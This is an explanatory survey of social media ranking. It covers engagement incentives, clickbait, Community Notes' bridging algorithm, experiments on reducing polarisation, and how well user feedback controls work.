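When Facebook began favouring comments and reshares in 2018, publishers noticed within months. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes an email from Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed. He cited a BuzzFeed post on what "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many attacking the post or arguing about race. Articles on self-care and animals struggled, and he said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, so Peretti had a reason to blame the algorithm.

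Political parties gave similar accounts to Facebook's researchers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack opponents so harshly but that "you use what works". These are recollections without a comparison group, and politics was growing harsher for other reasons, including the conflict over Catalan independence. But the parties were describing conduct that embarrassed them, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

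Other creators reposted copied content that had already drawn high engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2019 Facebook analysis by their co-author Jeff Allen, which found that this was the main tactic of people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, who ran many of the most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*, reports that three-quarters of the users who saw such content had never followed the pages and saw it because Facebook recommended it.

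Estimates of that audience vary widely. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) repeats the figure from Allen's report. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, studied 36 profit-driven networks and found that 27.7 million American adults on Facebook saw their content over about eight months. They counted only networks that Meta had caught and flagged for political content, which explains part of the gap. Among people who saw content from any deceptive network, political or profit-driven, such content made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed in the weeks before the election.

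### Paying and prompting creators

Payment can strengthen the incentive to chase engagement. Facebook's Instant Articles programme, which shared advertising revenue with publishers, opened worldwide in 2016. According to Hao, legitimate media ran six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. Clickbait operators there could earn ten times the average salary. Meta disputed Hao's core findings, and we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the change came from the payments and how much from the ranking.

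Sun and Zhu (2013), in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, compared bloggers who joined a Chinese web portal's revenue-sharing scheme with those who did not. The share of posts on popular topics rose by about 13 percentage points more among those who joined, and much of the increase was in posts on stocks, celebrities and sex. The quality of their posts also rose. Bloggers chose whether to join, so the groups may have differed in ambition, but the result fits the idea that creators who seek a larger audience both improve their work and pander more.

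Creators also respond to attention, even without payment. *The Impact of Social Nudges on User-Generated Content for Social Network Platforms* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with nearly a million creators on a video platform, in which other users could prompt some of them to post. The prompts immediately raised output by 13% and did not change quality.

Creators act on what they believe a ranking rewards, whether or not they are right. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, Shim and Jhaver (2026) surveyed 584 creators about hateful comments. The creators considered deleting the comments best for safety but thought replying brought the greatest benefit from the algorithm. Financial incentives can conflict with this perceived algorithmic benefit. In *The Monetisation of Toxicity*, Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2024) found that toxic comments on YouTube were associated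 with higher engagement but lower monetisation.

### AI-generated uploads

In the effort example, generative AI changes how much work it takes to make quality content and clickbait. If quality took less work than clickbait, creators would switch to quality even under engagement ranking. If AI halved the work for both, they would make twice as much clickbait.

The clearest effect so far is on the volume of uploads. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the music service Deezer reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer labels AI-generated music and keeps it out of recommendations, so the low share of streams does not show that listeners reject it, and the share might be much larger on a service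 that recommended it freely.

Paying creators to work manually may not restore the original mix of content once they can use AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models creators who choose between AI and manual work, and proves that no payment scheme of the kind it studies can restore that mix if the AI model's output differs from it at all.

### What a platform can do

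The most direct remedy is to reward satisfaction as well as engagement, but clickbait can fool the measure of satisfaction too. Return to the first version of the effort example, where readers never skip, and add s times a satisfaction score that rises by 1 for each point of quality and by m for each point of clickbait. A unit of effort then earns (1 + s)/2 on quality and 1 + sm on clickbait, so creators choose quality only if

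s × (1 − 2m) > 1

If clickbait does not affect the score, any weight s above 1 is enough. At m = 0.25, s must exceed 2, and at m = 0.5 or more no weight is enough. Survey models that rely heavily on predicted engagement are vulnerable because a trick that raises predicted engagement may also raise the predicted survey answer. Better measurement requires more surveys, which interrupt users, or human reviewers, who are expensive.

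A platform can also penalise the tricks creators use to rank higher. Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company removed it for civic and health content in 2020, but Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it noticeably reduced engagement.

Making tricks harder without changing what the score rewards can lower quality. In the version with readers who skip, raising the effort needed per point of clickbait from 1 to 1.5 cuts quality from 3 points to about 2.4, because creators still use clickbait and have less effort left for quality. Above 2, they give up clickbait and make 5 points of quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality falls in this way when readers are alike and clickbait still takes less effort than quality. They suggest that publishing an algorithm, which makes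 it easier to game, may therefore improve quality. This is a weak argument that publication helps readers, because if clickbait took no effort in the example, quality would rise to 5 but clickbait would rise to 6, and the post would still be worth nothing to the reader.

A platform can also charge creators an entry fee and return the money as rewards. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) finds that this can raise quality, provided the platform can observe quality. But a fee could deter newcomers who cannot afford it.

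Finally, a platform can commit to a rule before creators start work. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) shows that if the platform matches viewers only by topic, creators have no reason to make an effort and quality collapses. To promise more attention to better content, the platform has to send some viewers things that are not worth their time, because their attention gives creators a reason to produce the quality that others enjoy. The commitment matters because, once the content exists, the platform would be tempted to give those viewers a better match instead.

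Keeping such a promise conflicts with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep revising the proxy. Frequent revisions like X's may stop creators from using tricks to rank higher, but someone deciding whether to spend three months on a documentary needs to know what the ranking will reward when the film is finished.

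## Ranking for social values and agreement across divides

Engagement and satisfaction measure how a post affects the person who sees it, but not how it affects anyone else. Platforms and researchers have also tried scoring posts on experts' ratings of quality, a language model's assessment of the values a post expresses, and approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

### Ratings of quality

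Quality ratings usually apply to a source, not to a single post. Facebook, for example, demotes publishers it considers unreliable. A ranker can also use such ratings to add posts. One system in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* inserted news on topics that suited the user, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. The news came from 95 politically varied outlets that outside experts rated as credible.

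Clickbait cannot raise a rating that doesn't depend on users' reactions, but many people distrust the raters. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased, with Republicans much more likely to think so. Rating a whole source also gives a newspaper's worst article the same score as its best.

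### Values scored by a language model

A language model can judge each post separately. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had GPT-4o score posts from 0 to 6 on 19 basic human values, the same set that Epstein and colleagues used when they found that X amplifies posts at odds with users' values. Each user gives every value a weight w between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by

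score(post) = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + w₁₉ × v₁₉

where each v is the model's score for one value. This has the same form as X's weighted sum, but the user sets the weights and no term predicts behaviour. The table uses invented scores for a user who gives caring a weight of 1.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Total if achievement has weight −0.5 | Total if achievement has weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
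| Appeal for a sick neighbour | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Award winner thanks her team | 3 | 6 | 0 | 7.5 |

GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average. A single person's ratings differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. The model is therefore about as reliable as one human rater, but an error of nearly a point is large on a seven-point scale.

In the first experiment, 141 Americans saw two versions of their own X feed side by side. One kept X's order, and the other ranked about 270 posts by a single value that the person held strongly. Participants correctly identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best with concrete values such as caring (90%) and no better than chance with "interpersonal conformity", which means not upsetting people.

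In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their own feed 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and 62% if they had moved more. Their settings correlated only moderately with their answers to a values questionnaire, averaging 0.39 among those who could move all 19 sliders, so a platform could not safely infer the settings from the questionnaire.

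Both experiments mainly tested recognition, and someone can recognise a feed without wanting to use it every day. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found almost no relation between the order people created and X's order for the same posts, and concluded that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. X's algorithm had already selected every post in the comparison, so its ordering of those 200 or so posts is weak evidence of how it treats the thousands it left out.

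### How Community Notes finds agreement

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who developed the general idea, say it aims to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides" (quoted in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025).

One reason to rank posts by agreement across divides is that average approval may show only which party has more users. If a post needs approval from both sides, a large faction cannot promote it alone, and creators who want a large audience have a reason to write for people outside their own side. The platform also does not have to decide which side is right.

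The largest working example is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Meta runs a similar volunteer program, also called Community Notes, in the United States and has begun testing it in 16 Latin American countries.

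X's algorithm treats "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how lenient this rater is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is, apart from anyone's viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

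The system learns people's positions from their ratings, without labels for left or right, by placing people who rate the same notes alike close together. Film recommenders use the same kind of model, but they use the product to predict what a person will like. Community Notes uses it to account for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint, and judges the note by the remainder, i_n.

X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm, set this threshold, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) still reports it. A note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and a note in between needs more ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists further checks in the live system, including a minimum surplus of helpful ratings and a requirement that f_n lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

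In the example below, 90 left-leaning raters have f_u = −1 and 10 right-leaning raters have f_u = 1. All are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.3.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who call it helpful | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Right-leaning raters who call it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All raters who call it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Viewpoint of the note, f_n | −0.5 | 0 |
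| Helpfulness of the note, i_n | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For note A, fitting the left's ratings requires 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1, and fitting the right's requires 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.2, so the note stays hidden although nine in ten raters liked it. Until February 2022, X showed notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, so it would have shown note A but not note B.

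Praise from one side counts for little even if the other side hasn't rated the note. If only the 90 left-leaning raters had seen note A, any values with i_n − f_n = 0.7 would fit their ratings. Training chooses among these by penalising large values, five times as heavily for i_n as for f_n. This gives an i_n of about 0.12 and an f_n of about −0.58, so the model attributes five-sixths of the unusual praise to viewpoint.

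### What agreement leaves out

A rule this strict leaves most notes hidden. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the US think tank R Street Institute, Purnell (2026) found that X showed 8.9% of notes written by people and 18.0% of those written by AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. Most hidden notes had too few ratings, but X held back others, even some with mostly positive ratings, because their support came mainly from one side. Bertani and colleagues cite research in which X displayed a note on only about 13% of the posts that had received one. The notes appeared 26 hours after the post on average, while reposting has a half-life of about six hours.

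Agreement is also an imperfect guide to truth. Suppose most supporters of one party believe a false claim about an election. They will rate an accurate correction unhelpful, so it will stay hidden, while a note on a faked photograph of a shark will appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied 13 countries and found this kind of gap around recent elections. The algorithm would also approve a mistaken note if both sides shared the mistake.

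The equivalent risk in a feed is blandness. Bridging-based ranking would favor posts about rescued dogs over posts by a campaigner whose cause half the country dislikes, even if most people later came to think the campaigner was right.

The designer also chooses which divide counts. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the Community Notes model to 213 million ratings and found that one dimension was not enough to describe raters' viewpoints. The first dimension ran from left to right, and the second, which they interpret as trust in institutions, was largely independent of it. If two conservatives disagree about whether to trust health agencies but both find a note on vaccines helpful, the note has bridged a real divide, but X's model places them both in the same camp.

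Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left and right, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line and 11.7% of those furthest from neutral on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should have published them.

The rule may also change how people rate. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before X dropped majority voting with the seven months after. Contributors split less clearly into two hostile groups after the change, but the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators scored the later notes higher, though with only 80 notes from each period, the difference could be due to chance. X was also recruiting new contributors during those months, so the algorithm may not have caused these changes.

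### Ranking hostile posts lower on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) is the clearest test of a feed ranked for a social aim. The study examined whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. Without X's cooperation, the researchers wrote a browser extension that reordered each participant's "For You" feed before it appeared on the screen.

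A language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile. These posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment began.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers ran two parallel experiments with 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Participants first saw an unaltered feed for three days. Over the following week, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added about 11 hostile posts a day. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

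| Change relative to the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth to the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth to the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

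The effects measured afterwards are barely statistically significant, and each could be close to zero. Together, the results are stronger evidence than either alone, because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Most participants also noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

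Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with the less hostile feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the 2024 version, likes fell from 4.96% of posts to 4.15%, a drop that could be due to chance. The feed may therefore have reduced engagement slightly.

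The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in feelings lasted. Participants used X on a computer, had feeds with at least 5% political content, and took part during the summer when Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race.

### Five rankers over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for much longer and covered Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Its organisers held a competition for ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five or to an unaltered feed, from September 2024 to February 2025. The table shows the effect on an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations.

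| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals take conservative-sounding positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
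| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from the 95 outlets | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The combined effect would move a person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they cooled towards their own side. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side and well-being did not change measurably. Knowledge of the news did not improve, even among people whose feeds contained more news.

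Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers don't know why X differed. They point out that if X's ranking already maximized the time people spent there, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to increase it.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of this, with falls of 0.068 and 0.064. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation and the largest fall in users' experience, so a company that ranked by satisfaction surveys would probably have dropped it. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may just be "a downer", or that the rankers needed more testing with users before launch.

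These results are weaker evidence about bridging-based ranking than the rankers' names suggest. Both "Uprank Bridging" systems scored a post's tone, not who approved of it. Only Diverse Approval ranked by agreement between the parties, and it used a language model's estimate of average partisans' approval instead of real votes. Its effect on polarisation was not significant, though the experiment was too small to tell the rankers apart on that measure. It was also the only ranker that reduced time on X, which fits the worry about blandness.

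Many participants also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign of uneven dropout across groups, the kind that would bias the comparison most.

### Whether effects this small matter

Both teams translate their results into years. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so a fall of 1.5 points reverses two and a half years of that increase. The comparison is accurate, but because the trend is slow, any change looks large when expressed in years.

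The two results are also less alike than they seem, because the 2.1 points in the study by Piccardi and colleagues measure only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points in the Challenge measure the gap in warmth between the parties and include some loss of warmth towards people's own party.

A better reason to take the effects seriously is that a change to a ranking reaches every user and can continue indefinitely. One-off efforts to reduce polarisation, such as a conversation or a video, shift feelings by 5.4 points on average, but there are serious doubts that those effects last or that anyone could deliver them to millions of people. The Challenge's effect was still present after months of exposure. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker, because their extension did not work on phones, users influence each other, and politicians and journalists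 would start writing for the new ranking.

The last of these reasons is plausible given what Facebook's 2018 change did to Polish and Spanish parties, but an experiment on a few thousand readers can't test it. It also assumes that warmer feelings matter in themselves. The Challenge's researchers acknowledge that some political scientists find little connection between disliking the other party and supporting violence or undemocratic behaviour, and the Challenge did not change support for violence.

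### Ranking for well-being

No ranker in the Challenge was designed to improve well-being directly, but the researchers measured it with the WHO-5, a standard questionnaire about how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their daily life has interested them. They found no effect, as Facebook had in its 2018 holdout survey. *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media* (Piccardi, 2025) lists mental health and life satisfaction among the objectives the team wants to test next.

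The main obstacle is that well-being is not measured for each post. A system can learn to predict likes because each post either gets one or doesn't. A WHO-5 answer covers two weeks. A typical participant in Piccardi's experiment would have seen more than a thousand posts in that time, and work, sleep and family probably affected their well-being more than any one of those posts.

Surveys of how people feel while they scroll would supply far more data, but they may not capture how people feel over longer periods. In Piccardi's experiment, anger changed by about five points in the feed, but people's later reports of how often they had felt angry that week did not change significantly. A ranker trained to keep people calm might also hide news of a war or of a friend's bereavement.

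### Who chooses the values

Letting users set the weights, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues do, avoids imposing someone else's values on them. It works less well for polarisation, because a user who enjoys attacks on the other party can choose to see more of them, and the harm falls partly on other people.

If the platform chooses the values, it can steer opinion. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that a company or government could use value scoring to force its own values on a population. Even a list written with democratic aims contains disputable items, such as opposition to bipartisanship, one of Piccardi's eight features. A voter sometimes has good reason to oppose a compromise. Requiring a post to show four of the eight features protects most posts that do so.

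Chenyan Jia, who co-led the experiment, told Northeastern Global News, in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, that the team chose not to remove posts because of "censorship concerns". Anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the posts, but exposure to them fell by 91%, so in practice moving a post far down a feed is nearly equivalent to removing it. The participants had agreed to the reranking, whereas a platform's users might never know about it.

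Bridging-based ranking depends less on the designer's opinion, but someone still has to choose which divide to bridge. Using a language model in place of real raters introduces the model's biases, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite evidence that such models favour Western and left-leaning values.

Members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let users of the social network Bluesky choose or create feeds of this kind. Bluesky allows people to subscribe to feeds made by others. Users would consent to these feeds by choosing them, but the people whose hostility worries others may not sign up for a less hostile one.

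## Letting users tell the system what they want

Bluesky users can replace the whole ranking by subscribing to a feed someone else made. Most platforms give users narrower controls, which act at different stages of the cascade.

| Control | What it changes | How it enters the system |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested", "see less" | One post, and predictions about similar ones | Mainly as data for predicting what the person will dislike |
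| Follow, mute, block | A source | Following adds candidates, while muting and blocking filter them out |
| Topic slider, keyword filter | A subject | A slider raises or lowers scores, while a keyword filter removes posts |
| Reset | The person's history | It clears the record behind the predictions |
| Choice of feed | The ranking rule | It replaces the value function |

A filter removes a post regardless of its score, while a control that only adjusts scores can be outweighed by the other terms in the value function. TikTok's Manage Topics feature only adjusts scores, and Trattner notes that TikTok itself says it does not eliminate a subject. One button can both filter and adjust scores. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, when a user selects "Not interested", Instagram stops recommending posts from that post's author and tries to demote similar posts.

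A reset clears what the system has inferred about a user but doesn't change how it makes those inferences. After an Instagram reset, people can keep the accounts they follow, and the system builds a new profile from whatever they do next. Someone who resets to escape diet videos and then lingers on a few of them could end up with much the same feed.

### Why a working button can seem to do nothing

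*Probing the Ethical Boundaries of Personalization*, by Feng, Ibrahim and Yoo, lists the weights Twitter once published for its ranker, including 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −74 for a negative reaction ("show less often", a mute or a block). Suppose someone presses "show less often" on a post about sports betting, and this doubles the predicted chance that they will react negatively to the next such post. The probabilities below are invented.

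| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(negative reaction) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting post, before the press | 10% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.442 |
| Betting post, after the press | 10% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.294 |
| Best alternative | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.246 |

The press cuts the betting post's score by a third, but the post still ranks first, so the user sees no change. A second press that raised the chance to 0.6% would cut the score to 0.146 and move the alternative into first place.

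Pressing a button such as "Show more" or "Show less" may change a recommender's predictions only slightly, because the press is a single event in a long history. On Facebook, according to Meta (2022), a model represents each person as a list of numbers that reflects their feedback from these buttons. For people who have given none, it estimates the list from their other behaviour, so one person's press also affects the feeds of people with similar histories.

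### Audits of the buttons

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022). The study used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer pressed the button, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or nothing, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

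Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Even the most effective control, which blocks a channel, left more than half of the unwanted videos, since other channels cover the same subjects.

A YouTube spokesperson quoted in Bonggolto's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* objected that the study ignored how YouTube's systems work. Part of the disagreement is probably about how much the button should block. The study counted a later recommendation of a similar video as a failure of the button, but a person who rejects one cricket video may be happy to see others.

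More than a third of the people Mozilla surveyed thought the controls had made no difference. Users' opinions, good or bad, are a poor test of whether controls work. Feng and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more satisfied with a system when they had controls, even if the controls did nothing.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's mobile app with automated accounts. Each account first watched every video it was shown on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and skipped the rest. The researchers then copied its viewing history onto several new accounts, so the copies differed only in what they did next. For 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".

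Both methods reduced the amount of the topic in the feed, and the button was usually more effective. The accounts that pressed it had just watched the videos, so an explicit request can evidently outweigh watch time on the same video. The button is harder to find, since users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

In the last stage, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest and went back to watching. Many of their feeds filled with the topic again, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but it is a fault only if the person still wanted less of the topic. Any feed that responds to behaviour would do the same for someone who had become interested in cooking again.

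The result comes from 15 runs with bots that each had a single interest. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) also found that results from this kind of audit are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

### Few users, useful answers

Cunningham and colleagues report that, at most platforms at the 2024 workshop, fewer than 10% of people use controls other than following. One platform raised participation by as much as ten times using techniques such as prompts and more visible buttons. Defaults also have a large effect. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

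Explicit feedback is useful even when few users give it. A Facebook analysis from 2022 found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Facebook trained a model to predict dislike from light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and added the prediction to its ranking. After the change, "worth your time" survey scores rose by 3.3%, scores for helping people understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%.

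This is better evidence than a model trained on survey answers improving survey scores, because this model learned from button presses and Facebook judged it by a different measure. The presses also improved the feed for people who never use the button.

### Instructions in plain language

Recommenders represent posts as lists of numbers, which nobody could read until recently. Instagram explains that language models can now describe a cluster of similar posts in words such as "men's fashion", so the company can let people see and edit the interests it has inferred.

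Meta's Your Algorithm feature lets Facebook users type what they want in their own words, which a language model then interprets. According to Sizov (2026), *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (roughly, "Facebook gives users more control over their algorithm"), the feature came to Instagram's Reels in December 2025, to Instagram's main feed and Explore page in June 2026, and to Facebook that October.

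Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but that it combines users' instructions with its existing signals. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that a newly added topic gets extra weight for a limited period. So a user's request may be much more precise than a button press and still be one of many influences on what the system recommends.

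Dear Algo, a feature of Meta's text-based network Threads, lets people make requests to the recommendation algorithm in a public post. Each request lasts three days. According to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, Meta did not disclose how it weighs requests against other signals or handles conflicting ones.

In a research prototype for Bluesky, the instruction is the ranking rule. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a system with four stages:

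- Planning: a language model turns a description such as "thoughtful posts from climate policy experts" into a list of sources and rules for what to include or exclude.
- Sourcing: the system fetches posts from those accounts, lists, hashtags and searches.
- Curation: a language model scores each post against the person's stated preferences.
- Ranking: the system orders the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the person chooses.

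Users can inspect and edit every stage. Older Bluesky tools such as SkyFeed and Graze also let people build feeds, but their filters and keyword patterns take some technical skill.

El Malki and colleagues tried Bonsai with 15 Bluesky users over several weeks. Participants found new content and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. Their feedback favoured using both stated intentions and engagement. People who volunteer for such a study are probably keener than most. Attendees at the 2024 workshop doubted that users who rarely press a button would write full sentences to an assistant.

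### When someone asks for less and then watches

Suppose a user asks for fewer videos about sports betting, then watches one to the end the next evening. The platform can respond in at least four ways.

| Response | What it assumes | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction wins | Her considered wish counts most and has not changed | Someone who has changed her mind and forgotten the setting |
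| Behaviour wins | Watching shows a change of mind | Someone trying to give up betting |
| The instruction fades | Requests reflect passing moods | Someone who meant it permanently |
| The system asks her | She will answer, and will answer as she would on reflection | Someone who ignores prompts, or answers while tempted |

Dear Algo requests fade by design, and so does the extra weight on topics that people add to Your Algorithm. This is reasonable for somebody who wants more football during the World Cup. According to Sizov, Facebook may also ask follow-up questions about what people liked or disliked. Any question interrupts people, though, and many will not answer.

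The more tempting a topic is, the less one viewing should count as evidence that a user has changed her mind. Suppose a user asked for less betting content, and there is a 90% chance that she still wants less. If she has changed her mind, she would watch 60% of the betting videos the system shows her. If she has not, she would still watch 30% on impulse. One viewing is twice as likely if she has changed her mind, so it halves the odds that she still wants less, from 9:1 to 4.5:1, which is an 82% chance. Three viewings in a row would lower the chance to 53%.

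A system that ignored temptation might assume that a person who wants less would watch only 5% of such videos. One viewing would then lower its estimate of the chance that she wants less to 43%, and it would drop her request. The 5% figure may be about right for cooking videos, which few people watch against their will. Behaviour is therefore the weakest evidence of what people want on the subjects where they most need the system to keep following their request.

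TikTok's relapses roughly followed the pattern this suggests, with fewer for betting than for cooking, but the audit does not show why. The platform would also need to know how tempting each topic is for each person, which Kleinberg and colleagues found cannot be learned from logs alone.

Wrongly dropping a block also does more harm than wrongly keeping one. A person can search for a blocked topic or lift the block, but if the platform drops the block, someone trying to stop gambling sees betting videos again without having asked for them. This favours Trattner's proposal that an explicit pause or removal should hold for its stated duration unless the person deliberately changes it, while a softer "show less" can adapt to behaviour.

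The proposal needs an interface that lets users choose between seeing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. It also needs a way to remind people of settings they have forgotten. If a user blocks a topic completely, the system can't detect a change of mind, because it no longer shows the videos that might reveal one. It would help to ask users whether they want the topic back when a pause expires, which would also be a calmer moment to decide than the middle of a session.

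### Users who train the feed

Many people use their behaviour to tell a platform what they want, whether or not it gives them controls for this. Feng and colleagues describe research in which Facebook users visited the profiles of people they wanted to see more of. TikTok users replayed videos they had already understood and left longer comments to help the videos spread.

When people act deliberately to shape their recommendations, they complicate every method of inferring preferences from behaviour. The counterfactual watch-time model, for example, assumes that people stop watching when a video is no longer worth their time. Someone who lets a dull video by a favourite small creator run to the end breaks that assumption, and so does someone who avoids a video they are curious about because they fear getting many more like it. Both are using their behaviour to state a preference. Such behaviour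 may be a better guide than spontaneous behaviour to the feed they want, but a worse guide to what they enjoyed, and the log doesn't show whether an action was deliberate or spontaneous.

People also try to change what others see. In a survey of 100 users (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 2026), 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided engaging with it, for this purpose. Some do this in organised campaigns to promote creators they believe the algorithm suppresses.

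Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns of taste in its data. Suppose nine people like a popular book, four others like a niche one, and each fan's interest is 1. The strength of each pattern is the square root of its number of fans, which is 3 for the popular book and 2 for the niche one. If the system can learn only patterns stronger than 2.1, it misses the niche pattern and recommends the popular book to everyone.

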